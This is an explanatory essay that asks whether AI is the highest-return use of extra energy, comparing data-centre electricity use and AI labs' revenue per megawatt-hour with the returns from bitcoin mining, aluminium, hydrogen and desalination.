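# Is Intelligence the Highest-Return Use of Additional Energy? AI Compute, Its Returns and Its Demand for Power

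## What does it mean to ask which use of energy pays most?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings full of computers, and the chips run on electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the capital spending of five technology companies building these systems now exceeds global investment in oil and natural gas production.

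Some technologists and economists conclude from this boom that when the world produces more energy, the extra will go to AI, because nobody else gets as much out of a unit of electricity. Whether they are right depends on facts about AI, other users of power and the wider economy. It also depends on what "gets as much" means, and people on both sides use the phrase in several senses.

### Power, energy and fuel

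Power is the rate at which energy is used, measured in watts. A hair dryer draws about 1,200 watts, or 1.2 kilowatts (kW), so running it for an hour uses about 1.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. A thousand kilowatt-hours make a megawatt-hour (MWh), the usual unit for wholesale electricity prices. A million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit for the energy use of whole industries and countries.

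Data-centre companies usually describe their sites by power, in megawatts (MW, a thousand kilowatts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), while statistical agencies count energy. One gigawatt used continuously for a year (8,760 hours) comes to 8.76 TWh. Sites use less than their rating implies, at least for a while. The IEA notes that operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often start with a bigger grid connection than they need.

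*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) puts most of the older data centres in the United States at 1 to 2 MW or less, whereas new requests for a grid connection generally exceed 100 MW and can approach a gigawatt. The IEA equates 100 MW with the consumption of 100,000 households, or an average of one kilowatt each. The largest site under construction could use as much electricity as two million households.

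Electricity makes up only around 20 per cent of final energy use, meaning the energy that reaches users, according to *World Energy Outlook 2025*, a summary of the IEA's yearly report by the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Most of the rest is fuel that people burn directly in engines, boilers and furnaces. Electricity's share is rising. Electricity use grew by about 3 per cent in 2025, while total energy use grew by 1.3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

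Power stations connect the two markets by turning fuel into electricity. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid assume that an efficient gas plant converts about 45 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity. At that rate, a megawatt-hour of electricity for a data centre takes about 2.2 megawatt-hours of gas, which could otherwise have heated homes or fired a kiln. "Additional energy" can therefore mean more fuel or more electricity, and an argument about one applies to the other only after accounting for this conversion.

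### From electricity to tokens

Some of the electricity that enters a data centre goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment, and the rest reaches the computers. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.1, a 100 MW site delivers about 91 MW to its machines. PUE does not measure how much useful work the machines do with that energy. *Measuring and Standardizing AI's Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compares a good PUE to knowing that a car's fuel reaches the engine without leaking, but not how many miles the engine gets from it.

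AI data centres do most of their computing on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators, which are chips that perform many calculations at once. These chips suit language models because running a model consists largely of multiplying huge arrays of numbers. "Compute" means computing capacity in general, and people measure it in operations, chip-hours or the electrical power that the chips draw.

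AI compute is used for training and inference. In training, chips process an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference is the computation the finished model performs each time it answers or carries out a task. A language model typically generates its answer one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, and providers charge by the token. Training earns no revenue by itself, so its cost has to be recovered through later inference. Dividing revenue by the electricity used for inference alone therefore overstates what AI earns per unit of energy.

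One text answer takes very little energy. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, an article from an economist's newsletter, cites estimates from 0.24 to 2.9 watt-hours per prompt, about what a hair dryer uses in one to nine seconds. The IEA estimates that answering all of the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. But video generation, long chains of reasoning and "agentic" work, in which a model plans and carries out many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a 2026 presentation by the IEA's Natalie Kauf, charts text queries on a scale of tenths of a watt-hour and agentic ones on a scale of tens. Because the mix of requests is changing so fast, the energy used by an "average query" is a poor basis for measuring AI's energy use.

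An example with invented round numbers shows how the chain leads from energy to revenue. Suppose a group of servers, with its share of the cooling, draws 10 kW and produces 10,000 tokens a second. A watt is one joule per second, so each token takes one joule. A megawatt-hour is 3.6 billion joules and therefore yields 3.6 billion tokens, which bring in $3,600 at a price of $1 per million. If new chips halve the energy per token, the same megawatt-hour brings in $7,200, but only if the price holds and customers want twice as many tokens, which are both big assumptions.

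### How much electricity data centres use now

The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's April 2026 update. That is an average draw of about 55 GW. Their use was 17 per cent higher than in 2024, the baseline year for the widely quoted figure of 415 TWh from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) puts the world's electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity and roughly a third of one per cent of its final energy. Their share of electricity is higher in the United States, where Knowledge Problem puts their use at 183 TWh in 2024, a little over 4 per cent of the country's total.

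AI probably accounted for between 29 and 35 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2025, or a little over half a per cent of all the electricity in the world. The IEA counts AI-focused data centres, those built around accelerators, separately, and their use rose by 50 per cent that year. The estimate of their share is worked back from projections for 2030. Kauf shows AI-focused consumption tripling by then and conventional consumption growing by 40 per cent. In April the IEA expected the total to reach 950 TWh (roughly 1,000 TWh in the November projection that Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports). Those growth rates and the April total fit together if AI-focused centres used about 170 TWh in 2025. But "tripling" is a round number, and the agency's more exact projection for 2030, about 465 TWh, implies a starting point nearer 140 TWh.

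This share covers one type of building, and some AI work runs on ordinary servers in other buildings. Other methods give different estimates. The Federation of American Scientists points out that some analysts multiply the number of queries by the energy per query, while others start from the supply of chips, and that each approach needs its own guesses about efficiency and the mix of work.

Data centres' electricity use rose by about 70 TWh in 2025. If AI-focused sites' use grew by half from the levels implied above, those sites account for between two thirds and four fifths of the increase, even though they used only a minority of the existing power.

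### Average and marginal, gross and net, private and social

Returns to energy can likewise be average or marginal. The average return is all the value that a user produces divided by all the energy it consumes. The marginal return is the extra value from one more unit of energy, minus the cost of the extra chips, labour and other inputs that go with it. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid draw a parallel distinction for pollution between an average emission factor, which describes the whole mix of power stations, and a marginal factor, which captures what changes when demand rises. For a new load, the marginal factor is more useful. The marginal return is also more useful for deciding where to use a spare megawatt-hour, because the average can be badly misleading about how much value it would add.

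Revenue per megawatt-hour is sales divided by electricity used, before subtracting any costs. A hair salon takes in far more per megawatt-hour than an aluminium smelter does, but that is not a reason to send more power to salons, because electricity is a trivial part of a salon's costs and a second megawatt-hour would bring in no more customers. In the token example, suppose that chips, buildings, staff and a share of the training bill cost $3,300 per megawatt-hour. That leaves $300 of the $3,600 in sales, which is the most the provider could pay per megawatt-hour of power without losing money.

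The answer changes if the provider has already bought chips that are sitting in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection. The cost of the chips is then sunk, so the next megawatt-hour is worth much more than $300 to the provider, perhaps ten times as much. Part of this gain is scarcity rent, which is what the owner of a scarce input earns above the cost of supplying it, and it isn't obvious whether to attribute the gain to the power or the chips.

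These are all private returns, which go to the firm that buys the electricity. Social value also includes everyone else's gains and losses. A user may get much more from an answer than the few cents it cost, and people near the site may put up with noise, dirtier air or pressure on their water supply. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid conclude that American regulation and market rules may not fully account for such side effects, which vary with place and hour. They estimate emissions over a 100-year horizon at 885 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour from gas and 2,089 pounds from coal. If each tonne does $100 of damage, which is a contested assumption, the uncounted cost per megawatt-hour is about $40 with gas and $95 with coal.

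That cost is the same whichever customer uses the power. A smelter that draws the same megawatt-hour from the same power station causes the same emissions, so the $40 or $95 matters for deciding whether to generate the power at all, not for ranking its users. Side effects of the use itself can change the ranking, such as the benefit or harm that follows from what people do with an AI system's output.

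### Two users and one grid

Suppose a data centre and a factory are the only users of power in a region. The data centre serves its best-paying customers first, so each further megawatt is worth less to it. After all costs except power, the marginal return in dollars per megawatt-hour is 500 − 5*x* for the data centre when it draws *x* megawatts, and 200 − *y* for the factory when it draws *y* megawatts. Today the data centre has a small grid connection and draws 20 MW, while the factory draws 100 MW. The next megawatt-hour is therefore worth $400 to the data centre and $100 to the factory.

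Now 60 MW of new supply comes onto the grid and goes to the highest bidder. The data centre wins all of it, which brings it to 80 MW and lowers its marginal return to $100, level with the factory's. Then another 60 MW arrives. If the data centre took much of this batch, its return would drop below the factory's, and the factory would outbid it. The data centre's return falls five times as fast as the factory's with each added megawatt, so it gets one megawatt for every five that go to the factory.

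| | Data centre | Factory | Marginal return (data centre / factory) | Average return (data centre / factory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 MW | 100 MW | $400 / $100 | $450 / $150 |
| After the first 60 MW | 80 MW | 100 MW | $100 / $100 | $300 / $150 |
| After the second 60 MW | 90 MW | 150 MW | $50 / $50 | $275 / $125 |

At the end, the data centre's average return is still more than twice the factory's, but one more megawatt-hour is worth the same to both. A planner who looked only at averages might have sent the whole second batch to the data centre, which has no profitable use for power beyond 100 MW. That would have added $1,000 of value an hour, compared with $4,500 from the split that bidding produces.

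So AI can be the best use of the next unit of energy today, by a factor of four in this case, without being the best use of every later unit. How long its lead lasts depends on how steeply its returns fall and on whether the whole curve shifts. If better models raise the data centre's starting value from $500 to $1,000, it outbids the factory until it draws 180 MW instead of 80. Anyone who expects AI to absorb the world's new energy for decades therefore can't rely on a high return today alone, and needs a view on both the slope of the curve and how it will shift.

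Unlike such an auction, actual grids ration power by waiting time as well as price. As Knowledge Problem puts it, "Scarcity shows up in your wallet or your wait time." A developer who can finish a data centre in 18 to 24 months may depend on a transmission line that takes seven to ten years, and until the line is built, even a high bid may not buy any power.

### Three claims that people run together

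"AI is the highest-return use of energy" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that AI companies can pay the most for power, that AI produces the most value per unit of power, or that AI should receive the power.

Bids, contracts and company accounts are evidence of the ability to pay, but the money need not come from AI's customers. The IEA observes that data-centre investment has outgrown the companies' own balance sheets and now depends on capital markets, and so on what investors expect to earn. A company can therefore pay a high price for electricity this year with money from investors who hope for returns in 2030.

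A high bid is also weak evidence of high value when bidders have different budgets. If a hospital joined the two-user region and could pay at most $300 per megawatt-hour, today's data centre would outbid it at $400, however much the power was worth to the patients. Bids can also understate value. If an AI system helped to find a cheap drug, most of the benefit would go to people who never paid the provider.

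Whether AI should receive the power is a further question, which depends on who gains and who pays. Suppose a data centre produces more value per megawatt-hour than any other user in its region, but the gains go to shareholders and distant customers while local households pay for the new power lines through their bills. A regulator could accept all of this and still put the households first without contradiction.

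## Why do some people expect extra energy to go to AI?

An hour of skilled work costs tens or hundreds of dollars, while the electricity to run a computer for an hour costs cents. If the computer can do the work, its owner can afford to pay more for power than almost anyone else. The expectation that extra energy will go to AI starts from this gap between two prices. Step by step, the argument is:

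1. AI does work that people value highly, and will do much more of it.
2. The electricity behind that work costs a tiny fraction of what the work is worth.
3. AI companies can therefore outbid other users of power.
4. The work stays valuable as AI companies do more and more of it.
5. Companies can build chips and data centres fast enough to use the power.
6. Therefore, most of the extra energy that the world produces will go to AI.

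The first three steps could all be true today and the conclusion could still be false. In the two-user example, the data centre could pay four times as much as the factory and got all of the first batch of new power, but only a sixth of the second.

### Ten cents of electricity

Casey Handmer, a physicist who runs the synthetic fuels company Terraform Industries, gave a near-term version of the argument in August 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *China is killing the US on energy* that the companies building giant data centres care about whether they can get power and hardly at all about its price. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, wanted its Memphis site working as soon as possible, so it brought in a power plant mounted on trucks and parked it outside.

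Handmer's design for a solar-powered site follows the same priorities. Patel guessed that the chips for a five-gigawatt data centre would cost $250 billion. Handmer agreed, and estimated that the 50,000 acres of Texas land for the panels would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly 0.1 per cent of the price of the chips. To keep the chips running 99.99 per cent of the time, he would install about 2.5 times as many panels as the average load requires, plus a day's worth of batteries. That much spare generation makes sense only if an idle chip costs its owner far more than an idle panel.

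He then compared the cost of the power with its benefit. Suppose a subscriber pays $100 a month for an AI model and gets $1,000 of value from it. Producing a million tokens costs the provider about $1, and a tenth of that is electricity. Handmer therefore calculated that ten cents of electricity generates $1,000 of value. If power became 100 times more expensive, the provider could add $10 to the monthly bill and the subscriber would still pay far less than the model is worth to them.

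This works only if the subscriber uses one million tokens a month, a number that Handmer never stated. At an assumed power price of $50 per megawatt-hour, ten cents buys 2 kWh, which comes to 7.2 joules per token and $500,000 of value per megawatt-hour. Revenue, which is what the provider can actually spend on power, is a tenth of that. With heavier use, and the other figures unchanged, the ratio drops quickly:

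| Tokens a month | Cost of serving | Electricity | Value per dollar of electricity | Extra cost if power is 100 times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 | $0.10 | $10,000 | $9.90 |
| 10 million | $10 | $1 | $1,000 | $99 |
| 100 million | $100 | $10 | $100 | $990 |

At 100 million tokens, serving the customer costs as much as the customer pays, and a hundredfold rise in the price of power would use up nearly all of the $1,000. Heavy users presumably get more than $1,000 of value, but probably not 100 times more, since people tend to start with the uses that help them most. Agentic work also increases token use.

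The indifference to the price of power also depends on a large profit margin. In Handmer's example, the provider spends $1 and charges $100. If competition cut the subscription to $2, a hundredfold rise in the price of power would push the serving cost to almost $11, and the provider would have to pass the increase on to users or stop serving them. The $1,000 value to the user is also a rough estimate. Handmer first suggested a $10 subscription worth $100 to the user, then raised both numbers tenfold, and Patel, an enthusiastic user, agreed that the value was easily ten times the price.

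A more basic problem is that the calculation credits all of the value to electricity. The other 90 cents of the serving cost pays for chips and everything else, which are also needed to produce the answers. The same method would credit those 90 cents with $1,000 too, so the inputs together would account for twice the value that exists. As with the hair salon, a high value per unit of electricity does not mean that more electricity would add much.

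A provider that already has chips and paying customers would plausibly pay a very high price for power rather than switch the chips off. This narrower claim supports the third step of the argument, but only for existing chips. For new chips, Handmer's own view counts against the fifth step, because he expects chips to remain the hardest thing to make and the supply of everything else to follow chip output. If he is right, a new power station built without new chips to use its power would supply customers other than AI providers.

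### Twenty watts

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, takes the comparison much further in a June 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do everything people can do. Shulman's argument depends on machines that can take over whole jobs, whereas Handmer's requires only that an AI subscription be useful.

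A human brain runs on 20 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much power costs a fifth of a cent per hour, and millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. A computer as capable and energy-efficient as a skilled worker's brain would turn a megawatt-hour into 50,000 hours of work, worth $5 million at today's wages. Shulman thinks this efficiency must be physically possible because brains achieve it.

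He then asks how much of this work the Earth's energy could support:

- Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts to the top of the atmosphere, thousands of times humanity's present energy use.
- Capturing 5 to 10 per cent of it would yield 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ watts. Shared among 8 billion people, that is between 1.25 and 2.5 million watts each, which Shulman rounds down to a million.
- A million watts divided by 20 is 50,000 brain-equivalents per person.
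- A machine that works all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour does $876,000 of work.
- Multiplied by 50,000, that makes $43.8 billion a year for every person alive.

Shulman gives the total as more than $50 billion because he rounds the $876,000 up to nearly a million. He says the same power could instead run 10,000 robots, each using 100 watts, as a human body does. On Earth, waste heat would eventually limit energy use, since using much more than this would warm the planet too much. He thinks a transition of this general kind will more likely than not begin within 20 years.

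The chips in Shulman's and Patel's examples use far more than 20 watts. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip that newer models have overtaken, performs about as many operations per second as a brain, by Shulman's estimate, and Handmer allows about a kilowatt for each chip. Running one for an hour takes 10 cents of electricity. If it did $100 of work in that hour, the ratio of the work's value to the electricity's cost would be 1,000 to 1 instead of 50,000 to 1, and a megawatt-hour would produce $100,000 of work instead of $5 million. That is still far more than anyone normally pays for power. But operations per second are a poor guide to whether a chip can do a lawyer's job, which depends on the software. If the job took ten chips, a megawatt-hour would produce $10,000 of work.

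Shulman puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000. If its work were worth $100 an hour, the chip would earn that back in 300 hours, using $30 of electricity. An investor who believed these numbers would buy chips first, and Shulman expects a rush to manufacture them. While chips were scarce, their makers could raise prices and keep much of the gain, so a high value per megawatt-hour would not mean a high return to energy.

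Handmer and Patel apply the comparison to land. If a megawatt takes ten acres of solar panels, one acre can power 100 such chips (Handmer said 1,000, but his own figures give 100). Handmer concludes that desert covered with panels would be worth more than the best farmland in history. Like Shulman's $44 billion, this holds only if the work keeps roughly its present price.

### The view from the companies

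Executives at AI companies make similar claims, which make what they sell more attractive. City Journal reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a United States Senate committee on 8 May 2025 that the cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy" and that the abundance of energy would limit the abundance of AI. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman argues that once machines can build data centres and the factories that supply them, the cost of computing should fall to near the cost of the electricity it uses.

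OpenAI would gain from public support for that build-out. At the hearing, Altman called investment in infrastructure critical, described the giant training site OpenAI was building in Abilene, Texas, and mentioned working on Helion, a fusion-power company (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). According to Gizmodo, he has also said he wants OpenAI to sell intelligence as a utility, so that "people buy it from us on a meter". In *AI Doesn't Need More Energy*, Sasha Luccioni (2025) responded that the testimony reflected Silicon Valley's vision of AGI and that AI needs less concentration of power, not more energy.

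Altman's prediction about cost undermines the idea that AI will always earn a huge margin on its power. If the cost of AI falls almost to the cost of electricity, and competition keeps prices close to cost, then the AI work from a megawatt-hour will sell for little more than the megawatt-hour itself. AI might then use vast amounts of energy because it was so cheap, but its least valuable uses would be worth about as much per megawatt-hour as the least valuable uses of aluminium.

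Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, tells customers to think of a data centre as a factory for tokens. "Once you build, you're power-limited," he said at the company's conference in March 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Agents, inference and token economics*. Because the site's power is fixed, sales depend on how many tokens each watt yields. This reasoning favours buying the most efficient chips, and NVIDIA, which sells chips, benefits if customers accept it. Quartz described the keynote as a pitch for dependency. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, objects that revenue per gigawatt leaves out the up-front investment, which he puts at about $10 billion per gigawatt, or a third of the revenue in Huang's example. Patel's guess of $250 billion for the chips in a five-gigawatt site implies $50 billion per gigawatt.

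Huang's advice is sound for the owner of a building with a fixed grid connection, but it does not show that the building is the best place to send the power.

Elon Musk thinks that electricity will soon limit AI. He said in a February 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that electricity output outside China is more or less flat while chip output grows almost exponentially, so owners will have no power to turn their chips on. Handmer expects a shortage of chips instead, because dozens of manufacturers compete to sell solar panels and very few can make the best chips. This disagreement matters for the whole argument because the next megawatt will go to idle chips only if power, rather than chip supply, is the binding constraint.

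Musk's remedy is to put data centres in orbit, where solar panels produce about five times as much power as on Earth. His company SpaceX would launch them. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months (Fortune, 2026). In *To Boldly Go*, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis expect costs in orbit to match those on Earth only in the late 2030s, though they think some orbital sites could be viable sooner.

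Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that economic growth anywhere will be "directly correlated" with how many tokens a place gets per dollar and per watt. Microsoft is building data centres around the world to supply those tokens. Nadella added in the same talk that the industry would quickly lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy if tokens did not improve health, education and productivity (Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). His condition concerns whether AI should get the power, and a high bid alone would not meet it.

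### What happens to the wage

Shulman's $43.8 billion per person can't be a forecast of what anyone will earn. For 8 billion people it adds up to 3.5 × 10²⁰ dollars a year, almost six million times the $60 trillion that Patel gives for all the wages now paid in the world. Lawyers can charge hundreds of dollars an hour because they are scarce relative to the work that clients badly want done. With 50,000 tireless experts for every person, clients would soon run out of such work. The first hour of legal advice might save a family its house, but later hours might go to much less valuable tasks, such as improving the punctuation of a letter.

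Shulman says this himself. He values the labour "at today's prices" to convey the amount of it, and later in the interview he predicts that those prices will collapse. If energy becomes a hundred or a thousand times more plentiful and mental work becomes millions of times more plentiful, an hour of a lawyer's time has to become tens or hundreds of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast. In his essay *Three Observations*, Altman also predicts that many goods will become dramatically cheaper, while land and a few other limited resources may become more expensive.

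The effect on AI's lead over other users of energy depends on how much power the work takes. This table shows what a megawatt-hour's worth of work would fetch at different hourly values:

| Power used by one worker-equivalent | $100 an hour | $1 an hour | 10 cents an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 watts (a brain) | $5,000,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 kW (one H100) | $100,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 10 kW (ten H100s) | $10,000 | $100 | $10 |

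With electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour, a one-kilowatt chip covers its power bill as long as its work is worth 10 cents an hour. The chip itself adds about 68 cents an hour if it costs $30,000 and runs continuously for five years, so nobody would buy another one for work worth less than about 78 cents an hour. A fall from $100 an hour to 78 cents, by a factor of 128, is tiny compared with the one Shulman expects. Even if chips were as efficient as a brain, a 50,000-fold fall in the wage relative to the price of power would reduce the value of a megawatt-hour from $5 million to $100.

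As in the two-user region, owners would keep adding machines until AI had no advantage left over other uses of energy. By then AI might be using an enormous amount of energy or rather little, because the gap between today's wage and today's power price shows only how large AI's advantage is at the start, not how quickly it would shrink as owners added machines.

Shulman estimates that each doubling of compute has so far come with only about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. He notes that people once earned a living as "computers", doing arithmetic by hand. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic, but it isn't worth billions of times those people's wages, because the other things that the arithmetic was useful for did not grow along with it. He argues that AI able to do every job would be different. When a country's population doubles and its capital catches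 up, output roughly doubles too, because there are more people for every kind of work. In the same way, AI could run the mines, factories and robots as well as the offices, and people would shift their spending to whatever remained scarce, such as housing and medicine. Economists who doubt this expect the tasks that AI does not speed up to limit the gains from the tasks it does.

If Shulman is right, the demand for energy would be enormous, but much of it would come from the mines, factories and robots. His reply is therefore a better defence of explosive growth than of the claim that computing is the best use of each extra unit of energy.

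Handmer responds differently to falling prices. Where AI firms compete only with one another, he expects prices to fall to a small multiple of what the tokens cost to produce, while the total value of the work rises a great deal. He says that estimating AI's value from today's payroll is like valuing Caterpillar, which makes diggers, by the wages of the men with wheelbarrows whom its machines replaced. He also points out that petrol is about 100 times cheaper per joule than the cheapest food, and that nobody thinks the world lost out by running on it.

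He is right that a low price doesn't prove low value, but whether a falling price weakens the argument depends on why it falls. If competition between providers lowers the price, customers keep the difference, and most would still pay more if power became scarce, so AI companies could still pay for the electricity. If the price falls because people have run out of valuable things to do with more AI, the next megawatt-hour is worth less. Nadella says the price of a token halves every three months, a sixteenfold fall in a year. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the cause is competition, a lack of valuable new uses, or better chips and software.

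### Energy as a measure of the economy

Some people respond to falling prices by no longer using money as the measure. Patel imagines a data centre full of geniuses. Its chips, electricity and output of tokens would all be fairly cheap, so it would add little to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces. If it replaced well-paid workers, GDP might even fall in dollar terms while people became much better off. Patel credits this point about GDP to James Bradbury and the pseudonymous writer Gwern. In the long run, Patel suggests, it may make more sense to judge the size of a civilisation by how much energy it uses. Musk has said that "energy is the true currency" (PolitiQuote, *Elon Musk*), and Fortune (2026) reported in June his prediction that money will eventually stop being relevant.

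The complaint about GDP is partly right. People get a great deal from free internet services that barely appear in it, and Patel notes that oil makes up a small share of GDP, although an oil shock can do far more damage than that share suggests. Statisticians already address part of the problem by correcting real GDP for changes in prices, so a collapse in the price of legal advice would count as growth if they measured the drop well. They have more trouble with services that are free or entirely new.

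Energy use is a worse substitute, because it counts waste as output and treats gains in efficiency as decline. Patel notes that an H100 needs about 1,000 watts to do what a brain does on 20. If engineers closed that gap, the same amount of thinking would use 98 per cent less energy, and by his measure that part of the economy would have shrunk by the same percentage. The measure also can't rank different uses of energy, because a megawatt-hour used to heat an empty building adds as much to the total as one used to find a new drug.

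## How much do AI and other users earn from, and pay for, a megawatt-hour?

Handmer's and Shulman's figures describe what AI's work might be worth to the people who use it. Company accounts show that AI firms receive much less. In 2026 they received between about $90 and about $5,700 per megawatt-hour, depending on what they sold.

Most of these firms don't publish their electricity use, so analysts usually divide revenue by capacity. Annual revenue of $1 million per megawatt comes to about $114 per megawatt-hour if the site runs at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year. If it draws only 80 per cent of its capacity on average, revenue per megawatt-hour is a quarter higher.

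### One megawatt-hour, three sellers

Several companies can earn money from the same megawatt-hour. A landlord rents out a building with power and cooling. A cloud company fills the building with chips and rents those out, and a lab runs its models on the chips and sells the tokens. The landlord's revenue is a cost to the cloud company, and the cloud company's revenue is a cost to the lab, so adding the three revenues would count some of the money more than once.

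TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%*, a trade newsletter from September 2026, divides six landlords' recurring rent by the megawatt-hours they could bill for and gets $86 to $300 per megawatt-hour, with a median of about $175. For four companies that rent out chips, it gets $807 to $1,213, with a median of $941. The landlord figures depend on when in the quarter each building opened, as does a later figure for Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner turned landlord. NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) gives its third-quarter rent as $215.4 million on 485 MW, which is $201 per megawatt-hour if all 485 MW ran for the whole quarter. Rent had risen by nearly 60 per cent since the previous quarter, so some of that capacity probably started partway through the quarter, which would make the true figure higher.

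Labs earn even more. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million a year per megawatt, or about $5,700 per megawatt-hour (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, August 2026). That figure covers only the compute that serves customers, which he puts at about 40 per cent of a lab's total. The rest is used for research and training. Averaged over all of the compute, the revenue is $20 million a year per megawatt, or about $2,300 per megawatt-hour. Elsewhere in the interview he uses $30 to $40 million for the labs today, so $50 million looks like a peak.

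Anthropic took in $17.0 billion between July and September 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, cites a projection that the company's capacity would grow from 1.4 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2026. If those are year-end figures, Anthropic averaged between 3.1 and 3.65 GW over the quarter and earned roughly $2,100 to $2,500 per megawatt-hour. That fits Dylan Patel's number well once his is spread over all of the compute. Parekh also cites an estimate that a 330 MW site in Louisiana could bring in $1.3 billion a month if it ran only inference, or about $5,400 per megawatt-hour. This is close to Patel's peak, though both may come from similar investor estimates.

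OpenAI's figure is lower and older. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company had annualised revenue of more than $20 billion and capacity of about 1.9 GW in 2025, which works out to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research that year, so each megawatt-hour of inference earned roughly $2,400.

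The two labs' figures aren't quite comparable, partly because the labs account differently for models sold through cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, counted only 20 per cent and did not pay for the compute. OpenAI's ratio may therefore include some revenue without the electricity used to earn it. Mismatched dates matter even more. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* divides revenue rates from April 2026 by capacity from 2025 and gets about $2,400 per megawatt-hour for Anthropic and $1,400 for OpenAI. When capacity triples in a year, a gap of four months can inflate the result by some 40 per cent.

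### Coins, metal, hydrogen and water

Bitcoin miners run machines that race to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the network pays the winners in new coins. Every guess has the same chance of winning, so a miner's earnings per megawatt-hour depend on how many guesses the machine can make with that energy. According to TheEnergyMag, one recent model, the Antminer S21 Pro, earns $113 per megawatt-hour, and its more efficient successor, the S23 Hyd., earns $179. Miners of a smaller currency, Zcash, were earning $586, down from over $700 little more than a week before. These figures go out of date quickly because a fall in a coin's price cuts the value of the coins from each megawatt-hour by the same percentage. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026) showed bitcoin at about $56,100 on 3 December, after a fall of 5.7 per cent.

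Aluminium smelters separate the metal from its ore by passing a huge electric current through molten material, which takes about 14 MWh per tonne. The industry's trade association, quoted by S&P Global (2026), gives a similar figure: one smelter needs about 11 TWh a year, roughly as much electricity as Boston uses. A planned plant in Oklahoma would make 750,000 tonnes a year, which at 11 TWh would be 14.7 MWh per tonne. American buyers were paying $5,300 a tonne in February 2026, including a $2,290 premium over the world price that was largely due to import tariffs, according to the Reuters columnist Andy Home (2026) in *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts*. A megawatt-hour therefore produces about $380 of aluminium at the American price and $215 at the world price.

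Hydrogen and fresh water have no single world price, so these estimates use assumed price ranges. Splitting water takes about 52 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen, so a megawatt-hour yields about 19 kg, worth $38 to $115 at $2 to $6 per kilogram. Removing salt from seawater with membranes takes about 3.5 kWh per cubic metre of fresh water, so a megawatt-hour yields about 286 cubic metres, worth $143 to $429 at $0.50 to $1.50 per cubic metre.

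For the world as a whole, GDP of about $117 trillion in 2025 divided by 28,600 TWh of electricity gives $4,100 per megawatt-hour.

| User | Revenue per MWh | Date | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | $38–115 | Illustrative | 52 kWh per kg, assumed price of $2–6 per kg |
| Powered space rented to AI firms | $86–300 | Q2 2026 | TheEnergyMag: recurring rent ÷ billable MWh |
| Core Scientific, powered space | About $200 | Q3 2026 | NewsBTC: rent ÷ (billed MW × hours) |
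| Bitcoin mining | $113–179 | September 2026 | TheEnergyMag: revenue of two machines ÷ their electricity use |
| Desalination | $143–429 | Illustrative | 3.5 kWh per m³, assumed price of $0.50–1.50 per m³ |
| Aluminium | $215 (world), $380 (US) | February 2026 | Home: price per tonne ÷ 14 MWh |
| AI cloud services | $807–1,213 | Q2 2026 | TheEnergyMag: revenue ÷ estimated MWh |
| OpenAI, all compute | About $1,200 | End of 2025 | Friar: annualised revenue ÷ (capacity × 8,760) |
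| Anthropic, all compute | About $2,100–2,500 | Q3 2026 | Rijo for revenue, Parekh for capacity, interpolated |
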